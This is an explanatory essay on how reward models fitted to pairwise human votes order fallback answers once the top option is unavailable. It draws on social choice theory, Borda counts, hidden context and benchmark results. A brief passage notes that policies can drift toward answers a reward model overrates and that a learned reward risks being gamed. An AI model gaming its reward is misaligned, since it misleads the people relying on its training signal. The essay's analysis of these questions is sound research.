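# Do reward models learned from pairwise comparisons rank fallback options sensibly when the preferred option disappears?

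## How pairwise votes become scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Developers of AI assistants build reward models because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The technique that uses those judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

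RLHF usually has three steps, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with good answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Sometimes the answer with the top score is no longer on the menu, the set of options available for one choice. The system then has to take another option, called the fallback. Whether the scores identify a good fallback depends on what the votes measured and what the scoring rule adds to them.

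### Fitting a score to the votes

An annotator, who may be a paid rater or, more recently, another language model, sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this format may hide how strongly the annotator felt. Some projects collect longer rankings and split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the developers used every pair from each ranking, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

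The standard way to turn votes into scores is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Put another way, the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference of their scores. It helps to call exp(r) the strength of an option. An option of strength 5 beats one of strength 3 in five votes out of eight. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

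Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. The probability of all the votes together is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per vote. For a vote in which the annotator chose answer c over answer d, the term is

loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)).

The pair with strengths 5 and 3 has scores ln 5 = 1.609 and ln 3 = 1.099. The difference is 0.511, so the model gives the stronger answer a probability of σ(0.511) = 0.625 of being picked. The loss is −ln 0.625 = 0.470 if the annotator picks the stronger answer and −ln 0.375 = 0.981 if the annotator picks the weaker one. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result, which is 0.375 when the stronger answer wins and 0.625 when the weaker one does. If five of eight annotators pick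 the stronger answer and three pick the weaker one, the changes to the scores cancel exactly (5 × 0.375 = 3 × 0.625).

That calculation assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score and plenty of votes, but neither is true in real reward models. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, so every vote adjusts weights that all answers share. They need shared weights because each answer gets so few votes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the same formula. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare an answer with one other answer,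 once. An answer's score therefore depends heavily on what the network has learned from other prompts and answers.

Sun and colleagues also point out that the exact scale of the scores hardly matters for picking good answers, because any scores that put the answers in the same order as the true rewards will work. The same is true for picking a fallback if the system simply takes the answer with the next-highest score. The scale does matter when someone uses the scores to forecast how many people would choose each option.

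### What developers do with the scores

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL is a standard measure of how far the new model π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x, y) / β). When β is small, a slight difference in score can shift a lot of probability.

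Rejection sampling and best-of-N sampling are simpler uses of the scores. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers and fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers to a user's prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

The need for a fallback is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a system samples sixteen answers and a safety filter rejects the one with the highest score. The simplest policy is to send the highest-scoring of the remaining fifteen. The same need arises when a system scores actions or recommendations instead of finished text. An assistant may rate a live database lookup as the best way to answer a question when the tool is down, or it may recommend a hotel that the user then rules out. In these cases, the system reuses its existing scores instead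 of collecting new votes.

Lambert writes in the November 2026 edition that most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a transformer with a pairwise Bradley-Terry loss as the standard recipe. Learned reward models also remain in recent training pipelines. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that ends with RLHF against a learned preference reward. They put this stage last because they consider its reward the one with a real risk of being gamed. The stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

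Several developers of large open models, however, have moved away from the plain scalar version and use generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models and has the language model itself grade answers against written rubrics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder to game, while *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative ones. Which type works better seems to depend on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

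Some of these systems have dropped the scalar model but still use pairwise comparison. NVIDIA trained its generative model partly on human preference data from the Arena site. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, and the developers combine the results into rewards, so an answer's reward can depend on which other answers were in the batch. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead compares each answer with a fixed reference, and its developers use preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above. It is hard to say what the leading closed models do, because their makers have not published full training details.

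### Menus longer than two

So far the formula covers two answers at a time. The usual extension gives each option on a menu a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength on the menu:

P(i | menu) = exp(r(i)) / sum of exp(r(j)) over every j on the menu.

With two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It is also the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of top choices, each made from the options that remain. Here is the rule applied to three options with strengths 5, 3 and 2, before and after the strongest one disappears.

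| Option | Strength | Score | Share with all three | Share without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.609 | 50% | – |
| B | 3 | 1.099 | 30% | 60% |
| C | 2 | 0.693 | 20% | 40% |

The last column is 3 / (3 + 2) for B and 2 / (3 + 2) for C. Of every 100 people, 50 lose their first choice, and the rule assigns 30 of them to B and 20 to C. The gap between B and C doubles from 10 points to 20, but the odds stay at three to two.

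Those constant odds are the content of a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1959, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose every option on a menu has some positive chance of selection. Then for any two options a and b, and any two menus S and T that both contain them,

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | T) / P(b | T).

If each option is chosen with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the menu, the choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the total cancels in the ratio of any two options' probabilities. Conversely, if choices satisfy IIA on every menu, then fixed strengths exist that reproduce them, and each option's share on the full menu can be used as its strength. Assuming IIA is therefore equivalent to assuming one fixed strength per option.

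Votes on pairs cannot establish that people follow the Bradley-Terry rule when they see three options together, even if they follow it perfectly on every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models that an answer gets the same reward whatever alternatives were available.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already used the same name in 1951 for a different condition, which applies to rules that combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each person orders A and B. Luce's condition requires the odds between two options to stay the same when the menu changes, whereas Arrow's can apply when the menu stays the same and people change their minds about a third option.

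A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition and violate Arrow's. Halpern and colleagues show that when all comparisons are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for every answer orders answers by their average win rate against the other answers. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B's average is 70% and A's is 60%, so B scores higher. Now the same two annotators move C to the top and rank the answers C, B, A. B's average falls to 50% and A's stays at 60%, so A scores higher. Both sets of scores obey Luce's condition, but the order of A and B has reversed even though no annotator changed their mind about A against B.

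### Where the randomness comes from

Why should the share follow an exponential formula at all? The usual justification is a random utility model. Each chooser has a ranking of the options, drawn from some distribution, and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. One way to write this is to give option i the utility

U(i) = r(i) + e(i),

where r(i) is common to everyone and e(i) varies from chooser to chooser. Sun and colleagues spell out what this means for annotation: an answer has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator then picks the higher total without wavering. They add that the same formula also follows if the wavering is in the comparison itself. The votes look the same either way.

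The formula depends on the distribution of e. Gaussian noise gives the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Independent Gumbel noise, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)), gives Bradley-Terry on pairs and the strength-over-total rule on longer menus. Economists call the strength-over-total rule the logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the reward-model formula as its two-option case.

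A change of variable explains the Gumbel result. If e(i) follows a Gumbel distribution, exp(−U(i)) has the same distribution as the wait for an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of exp(r(i)). The option with the highest utility is the one whose clock rings first. If the clocks for A, B and C ring on average 5, 3 and 2 times an hour, A's rings first half the time. Removing A's clock doesn't affect the other two, so B's then rings first three-fifths of the time.

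These clocks are also memoryless, so knowing that A's rang first doesn't help predict whether B's or C's will ring next. Under this model, the people who preferred A therefore split between B and C in the same proportion as everyone else. That is a strong claim, and it depends on the noise being independent across options. But an annotator who likes one terse answer more than most annotators do will probably like another terse answer more too. Transport economists illustrate this problem with a standard example about a red bus and a blue bus.

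Random utility models in general do not require independence. Consider the same first choices as before, with 50 people out of 100 choosing A, 30 choosing B and 20 choosing C. If everyone who chooses A ranks B second, then B gets 80% and C gets 20% when A disappears. The odds of B over C rise from 3:2 to 4:1, even though each person has a consistent ranking.

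## What it means for a fallback to be sensible

A fallback can be sensible in at least three ways:

- It can be consistent, which means that removing an option leaves the order of the others unchanged. If B ranked above C while A was on the menu, B still ranks above C once A has gone.
- It can be the majority's choice, the option that most people would take from the remaining menu.
- It can be what the displaced choosers want. These are the people whose first choice was the option that disappeared.

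Three options are enough to pull these standards apart. Suppose 100 people have the following rankings.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 20 | A | B | C |

If all 100 people vote on every pair, A beats B by 65 to 35, A beats C by 100 to 0, and B beats C by 55 to 45. A Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each option then gives A, B and C strengths of about 7.07, 2.07 and 1. When A disappears, B has the highest remaining score. That choice is consistent, and 55 of the 100 people prefer B to C. But of the 65 people whose first choice was A, 45 (69%) prefer C to B.

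The relevant group depends on what the system was doing before A disappeared. If an assistant was giving everyone answer A, all 100 people need a replacement, including the 35 who would have preferred B, so B is the better fallback. If people were choosing for themselves and A sold out, the 35 who took B are unaffected. Only the other 65 need a fallback, and most of them prefer C. Economists call the share of displaced choosers who move to a given option its diversion ratio. The diversion ratios here are 69% for C and 31% for B, whereas the fitted strengths imply 33% for C and 67% for B.

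### What fixed scores guarantee

A standard reward model computes an answer's score from the prompt and that answer alone, so removing A can't change the scores of B and C or their order. This consistency is a weak guarantee, because a model that assigned scores at random would also have it, and it holds only while the scores stay fixed.

Fixed scores can fail to pick the majority's choice. Suppose seven of the 20 people who rank A, B, C swap their last two options, so that 52 of the 100 now prefer C to B. B still gets the higher score, because Bradley-Terry orders options by their average win rate when every pair is compared equally often. B wins 35% of its comparisons with A, and C wins none. If the model were refitted without the comparisons involving A, C would rank above B.

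Fixed scores cannot identify what the displaced choosers want, because the same scores can come from populations with opposite second choices. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on how many comparisons each option wins in total. Here is a different population with the same totals as the original one:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | A | B | C |
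| 12.5% | B | A | C |
| 22.5% | C | A | B |

In both populations A wins 82.5% of its comparisons, B wins 45% and C wins 22.5%, so the scores are identical. A is also the first choice of 65% of people in both. When A disappears, everyone who chose it in this population wants B, while 69% of those who chose it in the original population want C. No rule that uses only the scores can be right for both populations.

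The votes sometimes contain information that the fitted strengths don't. In the original population, everyone prefers A to C, and only one mix of rankings is consistent with this and the 65–35 and 55–45 results. An analyst could therefore recover the 69% from the votes, but not from the strengths alone.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation for a single user. Under the logit model, a user's earlier choices don't change the predicted average utility of an answer they have not yet judged. Picking A reveals something about the user's taste, but the model doesn't use that information when A disappears.

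### Sen's condition

The usual formal version of consistency is a condition that the economist Amartya Sen labelled α. Write C(T) for the options a person would be willing to choose from menu T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the condition is that

if S ⊆ T, then S ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S).

In words, an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.

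Read literally, this doesn't cover the fallback problem at all. If A is chosen from A, B and C, the condition requires nothing of the choice between B and C once A has gone. It applies indirectly. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, recall a standard result: if a person picks exactly one option from every menu, the condition holds across all menus if and only if a single ranking explains every choice. That ranking settles the fallback too. (They call the condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes it at least the third condition with that name.)

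All 100 people in the example satisfy Sen's condition, which is about one person's choices, because each has one ranking and sticks to it. As a group they violate Luce's condition, which is about the odds of different choices. Nobody picks C while A is available, but 45% pick it when A is removed, and no fixed positive strengths can produce that jump. So a developer can accept that every user is consistent and still doubt the Bradley-Terry forecast.

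### Taking the next-highest score or sampling again

So far the system has simply taken the highest remaining score. Language models usually sample their answers, and then the fallback depends on more than the scores. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy π* (the rule that gives each answer its probability) multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y) / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so

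r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

must be the same for every answer y, and the exponential formula follows. It is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s. It also holds when developers measure the penalty from a recent version of the policy instead of the original starting model, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows.

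If a filter blocks A and the system resamples until it gets a different answer, each remaining answer y has probability π*(y | x) / (1 − π*(A | x)). All the remaining probabilities grow by the same factor, so the odds of B against C don't change. The policy's outputs therefore satisfy Luce's condition, whether or not people's choices do.

When A is blocked, scaling up the probabilities of the remaining options in proportion is the best possible response under the policy's own objective. Any policy π falls short of the optimum π* by β × KL(π ‖ π*). Among policies that never return A, the proportional one has the smallest shortfall, β ln[1 / (1 − π*(A | x))].

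The proportions depend on β and the starting model, though, so they are not estimates of what people want. In the original population, the strengths are 7.07, 2.07 and 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write each answer and β is 1, resampling returns B 67% of the time and C 33%. Halving β changes the split to 81% and 19%. If β stays at 1 but the starting model is four times as likely to write C as B, resampling returns C 66% of the time, even though C has the lower score.

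Sampling also doesn't direct C to the people who want it. With the 67–33 split, about 43% of the displaced choosers would get their second choice, compared with 31% if they were always given B and 69% if they were always given C.

### The diner and the last apple

Sensible choices can be inconsistent, as in a famous example from a 1957 book by Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the version that Kalai and colleagues give, a restaurant customer chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also offers frogs' legs. No single ranking can explain both choices, since a dish that is best of three is also best of any two that include it. Two rankings can, if the customer uses one when frogs' legs are on the menu and the other when they are not. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, explain the reversal by saying that frogs' legs suggest a better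 restaurant. Perhaps the customer trusts a better restaurant to cook steak well.

The diner is less of a problem for fallbacks than for choice theory in general. Suppose he has read the full menu and the waiter then says that the frogs' legs have run out. The same two dishes remain as if frogs' legs had never been offered, but he still knows what sort of restaurant he is in, so he should still prefer steak. Sen gives an example in which the extra option is a bad sign. A visitor would accept tea from a distant acquaintance, but would rather stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. Withdrawing the cocaine would be unlikely to make the visitor want the tea again.

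Sen's apple example is harder to explain away, because removing an option really does reverse the order of the others. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote it in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A guest offered a basket with two apples would take one, but if someone else takes an apple first, the guest takes nothing, because it would be impolite to take the last apple.

Bossert and Suzumura keep a fixed ranking by adding a list of forbidden pairs, each a menu and an option that nobody should take from it. The guest always likes an apple better than nothing, but the norm forbids taking the last one. A developer can do the same with fixed scores. For example, an assistant that books routine check-ups might prefer the earliest appointment but have a rule against taking the clinic's last free slot of the day. The scores stay the same, but applying the rule requires knowing which options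 remain.

### When the reason for the removal matters

The reason for a removal can also carry information about the options that remain. If a hotel is full, its sister hotel across the street may be an excellent fallback, but if the user rejected the hotel because the street is noisy, the sister hotel is a poor one. The remaining options and their stored scores are the same in both cases.

Safety filters often raise this problem because a rejected answer is likely to have near-copies. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF and IIA* that for any message there can be others that are virtually equivalent. If the top answer gives a dangerous drug dose, for example, a paraphrase with the same dose may well have the second-highest score.

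Some made-up numbers show how much the reason can matter. Suppose a sound paraphrase is worth 8, a sound unrelated answer is worth 6, and either is worth nothing if it contains a serious error. Before the filter runs, each has a 5% chance of an error, so their expected values are 7.6 and 5.7. The filter then finds an error in the top answer, and the chance that the paraphrase shares it rises to 90%. The paraphrase's expected value falls to 0.8, while the unrelated answer's stays at 5.7.

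Running the filter on a paraphrase of the blocked answer will often catch the error, but it takes extra time and the new wording may slip past. Resampling doesn't avoid this problem, because removing the blocked answer doesn't change the paraphrases' odds against every other answer, and together they may hold most of the remaining probability.

If an option is removed for a reason unrelated to its quality, its removal is no reason to avoid near-copies. For example, if the best tool hits its usage limit, another copy of it with quota left is probably the best replacement.

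A reward model can take into account why the preferred option disappeared if the developer puts the reason in the prompt. "Recommend a hotel" and "recommend a hotel, but the user found the first one too noisy" are different prompts, and the model can rank the same hotels differently for each. The scores for each prompt are still consistent. Reusing the old scores fails once the situation has changed, and new scores are better only if the model has learned what such reasons imply.

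### Is menu dependence an error?

Some reversals look like plain mistakes because the option that prompts them seems irrelevant to the choice. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

Reversals can be self-defeating, which is a better argument against them than intuition. The philosophical essay *Rational choice* proposes that no sequence of decisions should leave people with an outcome they would have refused if they could have chosen from all the outcomes at the start. In one example, a guest wants exactly one glass of wine when the options are none, one or two, but always takes the larger amount when there are only two options. If the host offers a glass, and will offer another if the guest accepts, the guest ends up with none or two.

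Any strict reversal fails this test. Suppose someone would take only A from the full menu of A, B and C, but only B from a menu of A and B. If they must first either take C or go on to choose between A and B, they end up with B or C, even though A was the only option they wanted from the full menu.

The essay still rejects Sen's condition as a general requirement of rationality. Someone might be willing to take apples or bananas while cherries are available, but only bananas once the cherries are gone. That violates the condition, yet this person need never end up with fruit they would have refused at the start. Money pumps are also a limited defence of consistency. A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free, and *On money pumps* shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be safe from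 them.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the objectives, values or norms behind them. Research on animals gives this some support. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, describes a *Biology Letters* article in which apparently irrational choices resemble optimal strategies, because the presence or absence of an option carries information.

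One defence of Sen's condition is that it was meant only for menu changes that carry no information about how desirable the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions this defence but questions whether anyone can identify such changes without relying on criteria of the same kind as the condition itself. The worry is fair, because enough freedom to appeal to hidden reasons can excuse any behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of single choices from menus drawn from N options, and that almost all patterns need that many when N is large.

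An explanation for a reversal is therefore more convincing when it needs few rankings and has a clear rule for switching between them. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi study a rule that uses one preference for small menus and another for large ones, as when a parent lets a child make the simple choices. They show that this rule amounts to a weakened form of Sen's condition that allows at most one reversal as a menu shrinks step by step.

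It seems reasonable to presume that a reversal in a reward model's ranking is an error until someone can name the information or norm that explains it. The reversals in the noisy street and last appointment examples are easy to explain this way, but the one in the chocolate mousse example requires a further assumption about the kitchen.

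## How a reward model orders the options below the best

Taking the option with the next-highest score is a good policy only if the order below the top is meaningful. The order is meaningful if annotators share one ranking and differ only through random errors, because enough votes will recover that ranking. When annotators really disagree, the order comes from a vote count that still includes comparisons with the option that has disappeared.

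### The fitted order is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's votes but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such votes still orders the options by average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election with three candidates, this rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. A candidate's points on one ballot equal the number of rivals it beats there, so pairwise votes are enough to work out the totals.

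The proof is short. At the best fit, the upward and downward pressures on each score balance, which means that for every option i

Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ P(i beats j),

where both sums run over the other options j. The left side is the total that the model predicts for option i and the right side is the total that it actually gets. Now suppose B has a higher score than C. The model then predicts that B does better than C against every third option, and that B wins more than half of its comparisons with C. B's predicted total is therefore higher than C's. Since predicted and actual totals match, B's actual total is higher too.

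The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a score for each option that can be set independently of the others. A neural network shares its weights across answers, so it will follow the rule only approximately. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 1 as the options. For everyone, the utility of a number below 0.8 was the number itself, while the utility of a higher number was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility.

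The learned order can match the order by average utility from the best option to the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, given a mild condition on that distribution. They also give an example where the two orders differ. Most users of a college admissions assistant come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The few who need a grant gain far more from the information than the others lose by seeing it, but the votes record only which answer each person preferred, so the learned order puts the grant information too low.

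Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then compared how they scored a safe answer and a harmful one for prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness votes. The combined model did so for 25.1%, although no annotator was asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range lowered that share to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined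 model.

### A fallback that most people reject

The following population shows how far the Borda order can depart from what people want once the top option has gone.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 40% | C | A | B |
| 10% | B | C | A |
| 5% | A | C | B |

When every pair is compared equally often, A wins 70% of its comparisons, C wins 47.5% and B wins 32.5%. The fitted scores, centred on zero, are 0.57 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.50 for B. The reward model therefore ranks C highest when A disappears. But 55% of people prefer B to C, including 90% (45 of 50) of those whose first choice was A.

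C's lead comes entirely from votes about A. C beats A on 50 ballots out of 100 and B beats A on 10, which puts C ahead by 40. B beats C 55 to 45, which reduces C's lead to 30. Once A is unavailable, the votes about A concern a choice that nobody can make any more. If a developer refits the model using only the votes on B against C, B scores ln(55/45), or 0.20, higher than C, which reverses their order.

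The Bradley-Terry model fits this population badly, as the predictions for each pair show.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 74.5% |
| A over C | 50% | 65.5% |
| C over B | 45% | 60.5% |

The model misses every pair by about 15.5 percentage points, even though it matches each option's total exactly. Multiplying odds is a simple check for this kind of misfit, because under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Here the first two odds are 9 and 1.22, so A should beat C by 11 to 1, but the two tie.

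If the model fit every pair, B would score higher than C exactly when most people preferred B to C, and removing A could not reverse the majority's order. The people who would have chosen A might still prefer a different fallback, but this often can't be learned from pairwise votes. So the example depends on a serious violation of the model. A developer with many votes on each pair would notice the violation, but a developer with one vote per pair could not check for it on individual prompts.

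Removing an option that nobody ranks first can also change which option RLHF favours. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so RLHF favours blue when those are the only options. When green is added, the three who prefer blue rank it last, and the two who prefer red rank it second, ahead of blue. Red now has 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6, so RLHF favours red, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Removing green would switch the winner back to blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that controlled training experiments support their analysis.

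Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda rule with maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat it in a majority vote on average. When only two options remain, it selects the one that most people prefer, so in the population above it would select B after A disappeared. The system has to keep the results for each pair and recompute the lottery for the new menu, because a single score per option doesn't contain enough information.

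### The order depends on which pairs people compared

So far every pair has been equally common, but in practice the answers annotators see come from a language model that writes some far more often than others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where both answers in each comparison come from the same policy π. It shows that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts each answer's average win rate against π, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. It also proves that if the model cannot reproduce people's preferences on every pair, its reward differences depend on π, so another policy that can write the same answers but in different proportions will lead to different rewards.

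Changing how often π writes each answer can reverse the order of the fallback options. Suppose the population is still 45–40–10–5 and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win. If π writes A, B and C equally often, C's average win rate is 48.3% and B's is 38.3%. If π writes A only 5% of the time and splits the rest equally, B's average rises to 50.4% and C's falls slightly to 47.6%. A has the highest average in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the top answer would see no difference. In general, B ranks above C when A makes up less than one-ninth of the answers, and below C when A makes up more.

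If the comparisons come from a language model that already tends to produce A, then A will appear in most of them, and the order of B and C will depend mainly on how each does against A. Those comparisons are the least useful once A is unavailable. A developer who expects to need fallbacks could ask for more comparisons among the other options, although this means spending part of the annotation budget on answers that the system would rarely give.

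Uneven sampling can also worsen the main choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. For RLHF with a KL penalty, this ratio can grow exponentially with the temperature parameter of the Bradley-Terry model, or even have no upper bound, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. For Nash learning, the method Munos and colleagues propose, the ratio grows only in proportion to that parameter.

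Nash learning starts from a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. With enough data, such a model would give B a 55% chance against C however often A appeared in the training pairs, so it suits choosing between two fallbacks. But it doesn't always produce a ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a consistent ranking, where the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one. A system choosing among those three answers would need a further rule, such as a lottery.

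### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues use the term "order consistency" for the condition that the scores put answers in the same order as their true utilities. If that is all optimisation needs, the 15.5-point error the model above makes on each pair wouldn't matter, as long as the model put the answers in the right order.

A reward model that fully met this condition would correctly identify both the best answer and the second-best. But the argument assumes that each answer has one true utility, and that annotators detect a difference in utility at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger. Under these assumptions, no set of utilities could produce the votes in the example. A and C tie, so they would have equal utility and should do equally well against B, but A gets 90% of the votes against B and C gets only 45%.

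When people disagree like this, it is no longer clear which order a model should match. Sun and colleagues measure success by the share of votes that agree with the model's order. The order A, B, C agrees with 65% of the votes, more than any other order, whereas the Bradley-Terry order A, C, B agrees with 61.7%. A model trained purely to maximise agreement would therefore fall back on B. Sun and colleagues' simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won its comparison, from that answer alone. This amounts to estimating each option's average win rate, so it ranks C above B, as Bradley-Terry does.

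Even with one true utility, the guarantee is weakest for answers of similar quality. Suppose annotators are right about a given pair with probability ξ, and the reward model's training error is small, controlled by a number ε. Apart from a small fraction of cases, Sun and colleagues show that the model orders such a pair correctly with a probability of at least

(1 − ε) ξ² + ε (1 − ξ)².

If ξ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, this comes to about 77%. If annotators can do no better than chance, it comes to 25%, which is worse than tossing a coin and so guarantees nothing. The second and third answers from a good language model may well be too close for annotators to tell which is better. If they are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The mistake is more serious when strong, opposing preferences make the vote close.

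### What the benchmarks measure

A reward model can be good at finding the best answer but poor at ordering the rest. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, but picking the best one depends only on the 15 pairs that include it. The model could misorder any of the other 105 pairs and still pick the best answer.

Standard tests mostly measure whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of the areas, the reward model scores four answers and succeeds if the single right one gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across all six areas. Its results ranged from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.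 These results don't show whether a model ranks fallbacks sensibly, because the benchmark treats the other three answers as equally wrong.

The sixth area, Ties, has 102 prompts, many with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score is the share of prompts for which every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Malik and colleagues included this area to see how reward models treat equally valid answers, but it also works as a fallback test. If all the right answers rank above the wrong ones, a system that loses its top choices can still give a right answer until none are left.

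Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, ran four well-known reward models on these prompts. They also measured how often a model gave nearly equal scores to two answers that the benchmark treats as equally good. They counted scores as nearly equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread on that prompt.

| Reward model | All right answers above all wrong ones | Equally good pairs with nearly equal scores |
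|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 83.3% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 68.6% | 35.4% |

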